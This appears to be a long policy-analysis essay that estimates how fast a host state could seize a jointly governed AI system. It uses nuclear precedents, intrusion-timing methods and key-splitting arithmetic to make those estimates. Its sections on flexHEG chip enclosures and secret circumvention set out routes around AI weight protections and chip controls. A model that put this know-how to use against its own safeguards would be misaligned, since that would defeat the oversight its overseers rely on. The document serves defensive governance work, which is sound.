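A single discovery can thus greatly shorten an estimate that depends on one safeguard. In the invented example, a flaw that made the weights immediately readable would save the holder even more time than its year of secret rehearsal. The 1946 plan was partly protected against this kind of failure, because the spread of plants and the clear signal would still have helped even if denaturing had been useless.

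The board would not say exactly how much time a rival would save if the United States shared its theoretical knowledge. The saving might be negligible or might be a year or so, depending on plans the board knew nothing about. It was less cautious about the American monopoly, and reported general agreement that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after the report. It did not match the United States with one test, but the change had begun earlier than that range suggested.

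The United States took a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. No country ever had the chance to seize one of the Authority's plants.

### What Ukraine held and what Moscow controlled

The Soviet collapse came closer to a test, leaving the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal in Ukraine. Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of nuclear policy, has reconstructed the case from archives and interviews. Her *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (2022) counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 long-range bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and about 2,600 shorter-range tactical weapons.

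Ukraine could not fire the Soviet missiles on its territory. The Soviet Union had built its missile force as one system, with buried cables running to Moscow, and after its collapse launch authority lay with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and the commander of the successor states' joint forces, Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov. On paper, the four republics with nuclear weapons were to decide jointly on any use, and a special telephone would connect their leaders with Shaposhnikov. But Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, report an allegation that Yeltsin secretly gave himself the right to order a strike in an emergency without consulting the others. Their source is a remark by the president of Kazakhstan to the French foreign minister.

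Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted a "blocking button" that would let him veto a launch from Ukrainian soil. In April 1992 the head of Khartron, the Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems, told him that nobody could add one without Russian consent. Although Ukraine had physical possession of the missiles, Kravchuk could not launch them and had no technical way to stop Moscow from launching them.

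Even the people involved disagreed about who controlled what. In *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a forum on Budjeryn's book about the episode, the former US negotiator Steven Pifer recalls Ukrainian officials saying that no missile could leave Ukraine without Kravchuk's order. Budjeryn thinks Kravchuk's veto depended entirely on whether the general commanding the missile army would be loyal enough to consult him. Her version seems more likely because officials often have an interest in overstating their control, and it fits what Khartron's director said.

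Ukraine gained custody of the stored warheads without seizing them. American diplomats first believed that Russia ran the storage sites. In autumn 1993 Ukrainian officials told them that Ukrainian personnel did, and retired Russian officers later confirmed this to Pifer. Budjeryn's research suggests that the transfer happened through a series of loyalty oaths. Many missile and bomber units had sworn allegiance to Ukraine by mid-1992 and the guards at the central warhead stores by mid-1993, while the top missile commanders kept their old Soviet oath until early 1994. An outsider would have had no obvious date for the start of a breakout, because there was no clear signal of the kind the 1946 board had counted on.

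The tactical weapons worried Russia most, and it withdrew them as fast as it could. Moscow feared that a field commander might be able to use them, and some may have lacked electronic locks. The general who then headed the Russian defence ministry's nuclear directorate said that Russian forces were not fully equipped with such locks until 1993. When Kravchuk stopped transferring the weapons to Russia in early 1992, Russian officials threatened to destroy the rest where they stood. The transfers soon resumed and were complete before the 1 July deadline.

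### How long would independent control have taken?

The published estimates for Ukraine come from people answering different questions. TIME reported an estimate from senior Russian officers while Ukraine was still holding out against the START arms-reduction treaty. A second appears in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023), which presents the disarmament deal as a betrayal of Ukraine. A third comes from a feasibility study described in *Denuclearization Again* (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018).

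| Who made the estimate | What Ukraine would have achieved | Time | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Russian officers, in TIME | Deciphered the launch codes, especially for air-launched cruise missiles and gravity bombs | 6 months to 1 year | Russia wanted the weapons back, and alarm would increase Western pressure on Ukraine |
| Unnamed Western analysts, in Euromaidan Press | Broken the codes and gained complete operational control of the arsenal | 12 to 18 months | Unknown, but the article uses the figure to argue that the weapons were worth keeping |
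| Ukrainian scientists in 1993, in Budjeryn and Sinovets | Produced centrifuges and enriched uranium | 5 to 7 years | Finding out whether Ukraine could make its own material |

The Russian officers presumably knew the locks better than anyone else who gave a figure, but they also had a reason to make the danger seem imminent. Their concern with air-launched weapons makes sense, because these weapons could hit Russia and many were in storage, where Ukrainian engineers could have examined them without access to a missile silo.

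The officers' estimate was published alongside a claim that was probably wrong. TIME reported that Ukraine was making an all-out effort to break the codes and had almost certainly decided to become a nuclear power. But Budjeryn found hardly any Ukrainian leaders who wanted a deterrent, and the historian Robin Möser, another contributor to the 2025 forum, writes that Ukraine never tried to gain operational control. If the officers had been right about both the effort and the time, Ukraine would have had working codes long before the last warheads left in 1996, and Budjeryn gives no sign that it did. The six-month estimate could still have been right for a country that made that effort.

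The estimate of 12 to 18 months is harder to judge because the analysts are unnamed and their method is unknown. It does not necessarily contradict the Russian estimate, since complete control of the arsenal requires more than breaking the codes. The scientists' estimate of five to seven years is for establishing a supply of new bomb material, which Ukraine did not urgently need while it held thousands of warheads.

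### Codes, targets and maintenance

To use the weapons independently, Ukraine would have had to at least get past the codes, aim the missiles and keep the warheads in working order. An estimate of the time needed to get past the codes is little help in judging how long the other two tasks would take.

Ukraine might also have avoided the codes by taking warheads apart and rebuilding them. It had no warhead factory, but Budjeryn and Sinovets think its missile designers may have had access to a Soviet warhead design. Kravchuk sought American money for a plant to dismantle warheads in Ukraine. In the 2025 forum, Polina Sinovets points out that the plant could also have helped Ukraine rebuild them in an emergency.

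Aiming the missiles was a separate problem, because the Soviet Union had targeted them on the United States. In May 1993 a Russian official told the American embassy that Russia had removed the "flight codes", according to a diplomatic chronology at the National Security Archive. These were presumably the data a missile needs to reach a target. If so, even after breaking every launch code, Ukraine could not have sent the missiles to a target until its engineers wrote new flight data.

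Ukraine was well placed to seize and retarget the missiles it had inherited. Khartron had designed the guidance for 130 of them, and a factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built the other 46. Kazakhstan had inherited 104 even larger missiles but no missile industry, and Budjeryn thinks seizing and retargeting them would have been nearly impossible. The two countries faced much the same locks, but differences in what their engineers already knew would have made their breakout times very different.

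Maintenance was probably Russia's strongest hold over the weapons in Ukraine. Ukraine could service the 46 missiles it had built, but it relied on Russia to service all the warheads and the other 130 missiles, which ran on toxic, corrosive liquid fuel. According to a Russian account in *Russia in Global Affairs*, emergency work on a warhead had to be done at the factory that made it. In late 1993 Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, warned that the weapons in Ukraine would be safe to store for only another 24 months (the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Warheads Risk Catastrophe, Russian Says*). He was pressing Ukraine to start handing them over on 1 January, so he had a strong incentive to choose an alarming figure. But Kravchuk also worried about safety, and the newspaper found independent specialists who were concerned about Ukraine's inability to maintain the missiles.

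If Kozyrev was roughly right, a Ukraine that spent 12 to 18 months gaining control would have had only 6 to 12 months left before the warheads became unsafe. It could have extended this period by learning to maintain them or by bargaining with Russia. The chief designer at Dnipropetrovsk noted that Russia needed his firm to service missiles in Russia, and suggested trading that work for Russian maintenance of the warheads. Volodymyr Tolubko, the retired general who argued most openly for a deterrent, accepted that it would require close nuclear cooperation with Russia. For most Ukrainian leaders, relying on Russia defeated the purpose of a deterrent, since Russia was the country they feared.

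Specialists who looked at the whole task gave few dates. The Belfer Center says that Ukraine could have developed the missing parts of a weapons programme "in a relatively short time". Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, wrote in 1995 that assembling a deterrent from inherited parts would have cost relatively little at first. But Budjeryn says in the Arms Control Association's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* that Ukraine had neither the money nor the time to complete a full programme. These views are compatible if the first weapons would have been cheap and a lasting force expensive. Which of the two Ukraine needed depends on whether a few working weapons would have been enough to stop Russia from taking them back.

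### Why the figures are so far apart

The Ukrainian estimates run from six months to seven years, and the 1946 scientists' estimates from some months to three years. Most of this spread comes from different assumptions about the starting point and the goal, rather than disagreement about how hard a particular job would be. The 1946 estimate falls from years to months if the separation plants already exist. The Ukrainian estimate rises as the goal moves from deciphering codes to controlling the arsenal to making new material. Partners in a shared AI system should check that two estimates assume the same secret preparation and the same end point before comparing them.

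The remaining uncertainty is harder to remove because nobody attempted either breakout. Weapons designers can test a bomb, but no government will let another country practise seizing its warheads to see how long it takes. The people who knew the locks best had a stake in the answer and couldn't publish the details. The partners in a shared AI system would have an advantage because they could hire engineers to attack a copy of the locks and time the attack.

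The locks on the warheads in Ukraine gave Russia and the United States several years to negotiate the weapons' removal and carry it out. The United States paid for dismantling the missiles, Russia supplied reactor fuel in exchange for the uranium in the warheads, and Ukraine received security assurances, which Russia broke in 2014. American intelligence had correctly judged in 1992 that Kravchuk was seeking leverage rather than a bomb, which made a bargain easier to reach. Ukraine could no longer use a warhead once it had left the country, but partners who removed their share of an AI system from the holder's territory couldn't be sure they had ended the holder's use of it, because the holder might have kept a copy of the weights.

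## How can the breakout time of a shared AI system be estimated?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of breakout time for a jointly governed AI system. The closest figure is Gan's 12 months for a country that secretly breaks a two-power pause. Gan took that figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and fitted the model's parameters to reproduce it, so it is an input to the model. The model is more useful for showing how the figure changes with circumstances. For example, in the model, a rival that is equally far behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

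Partners in a shared AI system would have to make their own estimate. The simplest way is to divide the breakout into stages, time each one and combine the results.

### The stages and how to combine them

The invented example has four stages: taking the site (2 days), obtaining usable weights (60), restoring operation free of the shared controls (8) and using the captive system until the advantage is decisive (110). Each one depends on the one before, since the holder can't run weights that it can't read. The times therefore add up:

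2 + 60 + 8 + 110 = 180 days

Parallel work counts only as long as its slowest part. Suppose the partners' engineers leave when the soldiers arrive, and the holder needs 40 days to train replacements. It can do this while another team works on the weights, so the two jobs together still take 60 days. If the holder got the weights in 10 days, however, it would have to wait for its new staff, and breakout time would fall by only 20 days instead of 50. (The base example assumes that the holder already has the staff it needs.)

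When several routes lead to the same result, the estimate should use the fastest. The holder might get usable weights by attacking the chips that protect them, which takes 60 days in the example. It might instead pressure other members into giving up their key shares, which could take 90 days, or train a replacement model on the seized machines, which could take 300. The stage would still take 60 days. If the partners redesigned the chips so that attacking them took 200 days, the holder would go after the key shares instead. The redesign would add 140 days to the chip attack but only 30 days to the stage.

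The same rule applies to buildings. *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, an article on building security, explains that a defensive layer delays an intruder only as long as the component that is quickest to get through. A vault door adds little delay if the wall beside it is thin. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), US training material on protecting research reactors, accordingly lists "balanced delay" among its principles.

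A government could also try several routes at once, which would make its expected breakout time shorter than the average for any single route. Suppose two routes are each equally likely to take 30 or 90 days, for an average of 60 days. If the government tries both, and the time one takes doesn't depend on the other, it has a three in four chance of finishing in 30 days, and its average falls to 45.

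### How analysts time an attack on a nuclear site

Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for US nuclear weapons, has worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) explains that once an intruder is detected at a nuclear site, guards have to arrive before the intruder can finish. Analysts therefore compare the delay that remains after detection with the time the guards need.

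One of Sandia's methods, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), is simple enough to run on a pocket calculator. Sasser (1977), in *EASI on the HP-25, HP-65, and HP-67*, sets out the calculation. An analyst lists the intruder's tasks in order, with an average time and a spread for each, and marks where the alarms are. For alarm i, let aᵢ be the chance that it detects the intruder and the message reaches the guards, and rᵢ the chance that the guards then arrive in time. The chance of stopping the intruder is

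P = a₁r₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂r₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)a₃r₃ + …

Each term covers the case in which every earlier alarm has failed.

Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, apply this to a saboteur whose seven tasks take 10.6 minutes on average. The guards need 4 minutes, and a message has a 90% chance of reaching them. The site has three alarms:

| Alarm | Chance of detection | Time the saboteur still needs | Chance that guards arrive in time |
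|---|---|---|---|
| Camera covering the open ground | 30% | 7.6 minutes | Almost 100% |
| Sensor at the outer door | 97% | 3.6 minutes | About 13% |
| Sensor at the inner door | 97% | 0.1 minutes | Almost 0% |

The guards have only a 35% chance of stopping the saboteur, even though they seem to have more than six minutes to spare, because both good sensors usually detect him too late. A camera with an 80% chance of detection would raise their chance to 75%. If they kept the old camera but cut their response time to 2 minutes, their chance would be 91%, because the sensor at the outer door would then give them enough warning.

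Unlike the guards, the partners are in other capitals, and the holder may control the lines that carry the alarm, so the partners can't assume the 90% figure applies to them. EASI also doesn't account for whether the guards win once they arrive, but the partners' response time runs until the countermeasure works.

### Why delay before detection protects nobody

A stronger boundary fence would not have helped in the sabotage example, because the saboteur crosses it before any alarm can detect him. Sasser notes that nothing an intruder does before reaching the first detector affects the chance of interruption. Training slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2024) also say that delay counts only after detection.

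Suppose the partners in a shared AI system get their only alarm when the captive system starts up on day 70, which gives them 110 days of warning time. They would still have 110 days if the holder had needed six years to break the lock on the weights instead of 60 days.

The slides also treat an alarm as detection only after an operator has assessed it. If a partner's camera feed goes dark, the partner may spend a week considering the host's explanation that the power failed. That week counts toward the time to detection.

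The critical detection point is the last moment at which detection still leaves partners enough time to respond. Analysts find it by counting back the response time from the end of the breakout. In the example, the response takes 120 days, so the critical detection point is day 60, two days before the holder has usable weights. Partners who wait for proof that the lock has failed would therefore start responding too late.

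An intruder who understands this will work quietly until the critical detection point and then as fast as possible. Rivera and colleagues give the example of a cinder-block wall, which hand tools may breach more slowly than explosives but with less risk of detection. Secret preparation gives a holder the same advantage. If it does 40 of the 60 days' work on the weights before the seizure, the calculation becomes

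2 + 20 + 8 + 110 = 140 days

The critical detection point moves from day 60 to day 20.

Inspectors might catch some of this preparation. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside leading AI companies, with access to their premises, internal communications and work logs. Partners with similar rights over the contractor could notice a rehearsal there, but probably not one at an intelligence agency that had bought the same chips. A long secret project is more likely to leak, so a strong lock has some value even before detection, but the partners can't count that value as days of warning. They should plan around the 140 days unless they have good evidence that the holder has not prepared.

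### Replacing single numbers with ranges

Nobody would know in advance that the weights stage takes exactly 60 days. Suppose instead that it takes 5, 60 or 115 days, and the final stage 50, 110 or 170, with each possibility equally likely. The other two stages still take 10 days between them. These durations are also invented. The table gives the resulting breakout times in days:

| | Final stage takes 50 | Final stage takes 110 | Final stage takes 170 |
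|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights take 5** | 65 | 125 | 185 |
| **Weights take 60** | 120 | 180 | 240 |
| **Weights take 115** | 175 | 235 | 295 |

The average is still 180 days, so partners who finish their countermeasure on day 130, as in the original example, would have 50 days to spare on average. But they would be too late in three of the nine cases.

The partners should plan for the short end of the range, because they can't recover if a breakout is faster than they prepared for, whereas preparing for a fast breakout that turns out to be slow only wastes money and effort. The holder also chooses when to begin, and it knows its own progress better than the partners do. It is more likely to act when it expects to be quick, so actual breakouts would tend to be faster than average.

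However, adding up the shortest time for every stage can give the partners a very unlikely total. If the two uncertain stages are independent, the 65-day case has a one in nine chance. With ten such stages, the chance of all of them taking their shortest time would be about one in 59,000. Rivera and colleagues criticise traditional security analysis for combining worst cases in this way. In their example, an intruder must complete 28 tasks to get past seven barriers, and the average times add up to 3,227 seconds, or about 54 minutes. Halving every task time, a common allowance for highly capable intruders, gives 27 minutes but assumes that the intruder is exceptionally fast at all 28 tasks.

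The result can even depend on how finely the analyst divides the work. A cautiously low estimate of the time needed to blow a hole in a wall may be much higher than the sum of cautiously low estimates for placing the charge, retreating, detonating it and clearing the debris. A better method is to estimate the distribution of the total time and plan for a time that few breakouts, such as one in twenty, would beat.

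This still requires judging whether the stages are independent, because a holder with excellent engineers may be quick at all of them. If the weights stage and the final stage are always fast together or slow together, the chance of a 65-day breakout rises from one in nine to one in three.

How cautious the partners need to be also depends on whether they want to deter a breakout or be able to stop one. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection in time is enough to deter a secret advance, because a country that gets caught ends up in a race that leaves it worse off. But if it tried anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example would pay for. The payoffs behind these figures are illustrative, and the partners would have trouble measuring how tempted a real holder was,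 so relying on deterrence alone would be a considerable risk.

### Why AI has no counterpart to the SWU

The rules for combining stages are sound, but the results are only as accurate as the times analysts enter. When Levine (1979) recommended EASI to his colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Research Information Letter No. 23*, he similarly warned that users were responsible for making sure their data reflected the real security system. For Iran, analysts could measure enrichment work in SWU and rely on twice as many centrifuges finishing in half the time.

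Compute is the nearest equivalent for AI, because inspectors can count chips. If the holder's fastest route were to train a replacement model, the number of chips would give a rough idea of the time needed. But the rate at which chips produce progress isn't known. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, but that figure isn't backed by a physical law, unlike the formula for separative work.

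There is no useful way to measure progress toward breaking a control. Engineers who have attacked one for 30 days can't tell whether they are halfway through. They may find a flaw the next morning or never, and doubling the team won't necessarily halve the time. A flaw, once found, may let them break every copy of the control, whereas a second bomb's worth of uranium takes as much separative work as the first. The holder may not even need to break many copies, since extracting a powerful model may require only one compromised device, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes.

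The research behind such a discovery is also easy to hide. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* points out that an Iranian nuclear test would very likely have been detected. Iran would therefore have had to either test and risk exposure or accept less confidence in its design. A team attacking a chip does not face this choice, because it can test its method on a workbench without anyone outside the room knowing that it worked.

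If the partners hire a test team to attack a copy of the control for 60 days and the team fails, this doesn't show that the control would hold for 60 days against the holder. Even if 19 out of 20 competent teams would break the control in that time, the partners might have hired the one that wouldn't. To be 95% confident that fewer than one team in twenty could break it, they would need 59 independent teams, each as good as the holder's, to try and fail. Test teams may not be that good, because the holder might have better equipment or years of practice, or might have supplied the chips and hidden a flaw in them.

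A successful attempt is much more informative. If the test team gets through on day 20, the partners know that an estimate of 60 days is too high for a holder with similar skills and tools.

Physical security has a milder version of this problem. In the demonstration by Rivera and colleagues, testers tried most tasks only three to five times, and some just once. In some experiments, they also got faster with practice, while a real intruder usually has only one attempt. But an analyst can learn something about similar walls by testing one. Sandia's software for finding the best path into a site can therefore use a library of ways to defeat each kind of barrier, which the laboratory has developed and validated over many years.

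The controls on a shared AI system would be too new to have such a record, so the partners' list of routes would probably be incomplete. A missing route can only make the true time shorter than the estimate, which is another reason to plan for the short end of the range.

### What the partners can still learn

An unreliable estimate of the total breakout time can still help the partners compare designs and find the weakest stage. Rivera and colleagues take a similar view of Sandia's path-finding software, which they think ranks paths of comparable length reasonably well, but they advise analysts to treat the probabilities themselves with "significant skepticism".

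One simple test is to assume that a stage takes no time and check whether the partners would still be in time. The table applies this test to the invented example, again assuming that the partners complete their countermeasure on day 130.

| Stage that takes no time | Remaining breakout time | Result for the partners |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the site | 178 days | 48 days to spare |
| Obtaining usable weights | 120 days | 10 days late |
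| Restoring operation | 172 days | 42 days to spare |
| Gaining a decisive advantage | 70 days | 60 days late |

The partners could still succeed if either of the short stages caused no delay, so thicker doors would gain them little. The lock on the weights matters more. If it failed at once, their 120-day response would take all of the remaining 120 days, so even immediate detection wouldn't be enough. They would have to respond faster or find a way to slow the final stage. These conclusions hold even if the 60-day figure is inaccurate, but they depend on rough values for the final stage and the response time.

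Comparisons between designs are most reliable when the designs share unknowns, as in Nephew's comparison of Iran's breakout time with and without the deal. If two designs use the same encryption and chips, partners can be fairly confident that requiring six key shares is safer than requiring two, because an undiscovered flaw in the encryption or chips would affect both. They have much less reason to trust a ranking of two different kinds of lock, because a newly found flaw could defeat only the one they ranked first.

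## How long could the controls delay a holder who has the hardware?

In the invented example, the holder gets usable weights in 60 days by attacking the protection on the machines, which is faster than collecting the missing key shares or training a replacement. Published figures allow a proper calculation only of the time needed to train a replacement, and that time limits how much delay the other protections can add.

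### What a holder learns from five key shares

Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, decrypting the weights takes six of the nine founders' shares. If the United States persuaded four allies to hand over theirs, it would have five shares but know no more about the key than it did with one.

A smaller case shows why. Suppose the key is a whole number from 0 to 10, and any two shares are enough to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, also a whole number from 0 to 10. Member 1's share is the key plus the slope, member 2's is the key plus twice the slope, and so on. If a total is above 10, the computer subtracts 11 until it is 10 or less. If member 1's share is 7, the key could be 0 with a slope of 7, 1 with a slope of 6, and so on through all eleven keys. All eleven keys remain equally likely because the computer was equally likely to pick any slope.

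The same is true of the fifth-degree curve used with a threshold of six. A holder with five shares can pick any key and find one curve that fits both that key and the shares. The five shares therefore give no information about which key is correct, so a faster computer wouldn't help the holder work it out from them.

Decrypting the weights by trying every possible key would take the holder impractically long. A standard 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Even if 200,000 H100s could test one key with every operation, which is far beyond what they can do, trying them all would take more than 10⁴⁹ years.

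So the holder has to get the sixth share by bargaining, threats or theft. Four partners can stop it by refusing, because the holder and the other four have only five shares between them. Theft is less likely to work if the partners protect their shares in different ways. Suppose, for illustration, that the holder has a 10% chance of stealing any one partner's share. If the thefts are independent, it has about one chance in 2,300 of getting the five it needs. But if all eight use the same storage device, and the holder has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that opens all of them, it has a 10% chance of getting the five shares.

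Partners could also destroy their shares once they detect a seizure. If four partners destroy theirs, only five shares remain, and nobody, including the partners, can ever decrypt that copy. The example allows 90 days for a holder to obtain the missing shares, but that figure is a guess about politics and espionage.

### Training a replacement

A holder without the key still has the chips, and it can use them to train a similar model. The time this takes, in seconds, is

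C / (N × s × u)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, N is the number of chips, s is each chip's rated speed in operations per second, and u is the utilisation, or the share of that speed the run achieves.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That was the largest published estimate in September 2025, and a year later Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Developers of newer models may well have used more without publishing a figure. On 200,000 H100s with a rated speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ and 35% utilisation, the calculation is

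5 × 10²⁶ / (200,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35) ≈ 7.2 million seconds, or 84 days

This is much less than the 300 days that the example allowed for retraining. Suppose, then, that no holder could ever collect the key shares or breach the machines. Breakout would take

2 + 84 + 8 + 110 = 204 days

A perfect lock would therefore add only 24 days to the original 180. (The holder would have to restore operation before training the replacement rather than after, but the total is the same.)

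Even 24 days may be an overestimate. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train, which is 51 days on 200,000 chips. The speed used above is for 16-bit arithmetic, and the 8-bit rating in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* is twice as high. At the same utilisation, a run entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would take 42 days. In either case, retraining would be faster than spending 60 days on the lock, so breakout would take 171 or 162 days however good the lock was.

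The delay also depends on how large the training run is relative to the available hardware. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known data centre has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. The table uses the same speed and utilisation as the 84-day calculation.

| Training run | On 200,000 H100s | On 700,000 H100s |
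|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 84 days | 24 days |
| Five times Grok 4 | 418 days | 119 days |

Partners can estimate the limit for their own system more simply. A holder with all the machines used for the final training run could repeat it in about the time it first took, and a holder with half of them would need about twice as long. MacAskill would put half of the project's data centres in the United States. If a run across all of them took 90 days, the United States would need about 180 days to repeat it on its own half. Spreading the machines across countries therefore raises the limit, which better encryption can't do.

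All these figures assume the holder already has the training data, the code and experienced staff. Epoch AI points out that "training compute" covers only the final run, not the experiments before it. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025 was about $9 billion, while Epoch puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. A holder that had to repeat years of experiments would need far longer than 84 days. A host state could probably seize the contractor's code and records, but would have more trouble keeping foreign engineers.

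A training run of the same size also doesn't guarantee an equally good model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and the more capable GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run.

The holder also needs chips that will run its programs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips that would block large training runs without authorisation. If such controls worked, the holder couldn't retrain the system on the seized machines, and splitting the key would be much more useful. But the holder might have other chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American companies, held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Locks on the shared machines would do little to stop the United States from training a replacement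 elsewhere.

### When the weights are already readable

Splitting the key protects a stored copy of the weights, but in practice the chips need unencrypted weights to run the model. So while the system is operating, the members have already combined their shares, and the chips' memory holds readable weights.

Encryption can reduce the number of places where the weights are exposed. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that encrypting the fast links between chips would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and that encrypting all traffic to and from its memory would take about 11%. But the chip would still have to decrypt the weights to use them.

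A holder that seizes the site during operation may therefore not need any more key shares. If nothing else protected the weights, the 60-day stage would almost disappear and breakout would take about 120 days. But breaching a single device may not be enough to copy the model, because developers usually spread a large model over many chips, and one chip's memory may contain only a fragment. Whether one device is enough depends on what else the holder finds on it, such as a key that other machines share.

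The partners could require that their key shares be combined again after every restart, but large installations fail often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Running a finished model may involve fewer interruptions than training one, but six governments would still be unlikely to want to approve every restart. The designers would therefore be tempted to leave a usable key on site, where the holder could look for it.

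Permission to operate could also expire unless the partners renewed it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives three months as an example of how long a set of rules on such chips might last. If the partners renewed the system's permission on that schedule, a holder that struck just after a renewal could keep it running for almost 90 days, half the breakout time in the example. Daily renewal would prevent this, but then a broken communications link could shut the system down within a day.

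A kill switch or a power cut may help more. Chip memory normally loses its contents without power, so if the partners shut the machines down before the holder copies the weights, the holder will have only the encrypted version.

### How well protected hardware resists a state

Until the machines shut down, the delay depends on how well they protect what is inside them. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed design that seals an AI chip in an enclosure with a small processor that checks what the chip is doing. As *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes it, any attempt to tamper with the enclosure would wipe the secret information inside and could permanently disable the chip.

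Simpler enclosures only show afterwards that somebody has opened them. Inspectors can use them to catch secret tampering, which makes a holder's preparation riskier. After an open seizure, the partners already know the holder is tampering, so only an enclosure that destroys something when opened adds delay.

Petrie and Aarne conclude that the best existing enclosures are very hard to get past, but that states can probably do it, and that the cost per device is difficult to estimate. When they wrote, only four products had the top rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM device.

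These products don't have to cope with an AI chip, which can give off 1,200 watts of heat and exchanges huge amounts of data with neighbouring chips. An enclosure for such a chip has to let the heat and data through without giving an attacker a way in. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed this as a problem that needed more research, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also said that adapting enclosures to AI chips might take substantial work.

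A shared system founded soon might have to rely on weaker protection. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne noted that Nvidia didn't claim its secure mode would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. They thought flexHEG equipment might be ready in two to four years if it proved easy to add to existing hardware. If manufacturers had to build it into new chips, they estimated it would be 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips displaced the older ones in leading AI development. The flexHEG studies, including theirs, give no estimate of how many days a state would need to break in.

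Freeing the chips to run other programs may take much longer than copying the weights, because the holder might have to modify thousands or even millions of chips. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 technicians who each freed five chips a day would need 40 days to free 200,000. A flaw in the controlling software could let the holder free them all much faster.

### What a rating in days would require

FIPS 140 gives a device a level from 1 to 4, which partners can't compare with their response time. People who buy safes have a more useful measure. An American safe rated TL-30, for example, has resisted testers with specified tools for 30 minutes of working time, and a bank can compare that with how long the police take to arrive.

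A rating of how many days AI hardware can resist attack would have to specify the attackers' skills and equipment. It would also have to define success, since copying the weights from one machine is a much smaller job than unlocking 200,000 chips. If the attacker is a host state, the testers should probably assume a large budget, full knowledge of the design and plenty of identical machines to practise on.

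The rating would need separate times for finding a method and for applying it, because a holder can find the method in secret before the seizure. If the 60 days in the example were 55 to find a method and five to apply it, partners who saw only a rating of "60 days" would badly overestimate their protection. The time for finding a method would also need an expiry date, because tools improve and other people may publish what they find.

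Testers would have to consider the whole site as well as the single device, because a data centre contains thousands of machines. An enclosure that wipes its keys gives an attacker only one try, unlike a safe, which a burglar can keep working on. But if each try has a 10% chance of success and breaching any one machine is enough, a holder that makes 50 independent tries on different machines has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

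Petrie and Aarne recommend hiring outside attackers to test enclosures under conditions close to real use, including routine maintenance, which a holder could use as cover for tampering. They add that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge what is feasible. If the holder is one of those governments, it may have a better idea of the true rating than its partners.

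### Circumvention developed in secret

According to the same paper, a state trying to get round chip controls secretly might use hundreds of specialists, and one openly breaking an agreement might use thousands. A state that helps design or manufacture the hardware could also plant subtle weaknesses, which the other members would find very hard to rule out.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes several defences, including surprise inspections, cameras, and logs that show when each chip was switched off. It also suggests closely examining about one in a thousand finished devices. If 1,000 devices carried a hidden flaw, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. This is a real obstacle to freeing chips in large numbers, but a holder that needs only one flawed device to copy the weights would face a 0.1% chance of detection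 from the sampling.

The paper's most worrying case is a state that finds a way to free a very large number of chips and then refuses to approve any change to the rules. The other members would then still be bound by rules the cheater had escaped. Partly for this reason, agreements that only verify what members do would probably be more stable, according to the paper, than agreements that make the chips enforce rules. With verification alone, the other members could drop their own restraint at once. Partners in a shared AI system can't give up enforcement so easily, since they depend on the locks for delay, but they can deny the holder a veto over rule changes. If changing the rules took six of nine signatures, the eight partners could free their own machines without the holder's consent.

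The partners could also build the enclosures for the machines on the holder's soil, so the holder would have to break hardware it hadn't designed. The paper suggests a similar arrangement for two rival blocs. Each might make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a reason to make them as hard to open as possible. The holder would probably fear that the partners had hidden a means of sabotage inside, and might refuse to join unless its own engineers could study the design first.

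## How long from free use of the system to a decisive advantage?

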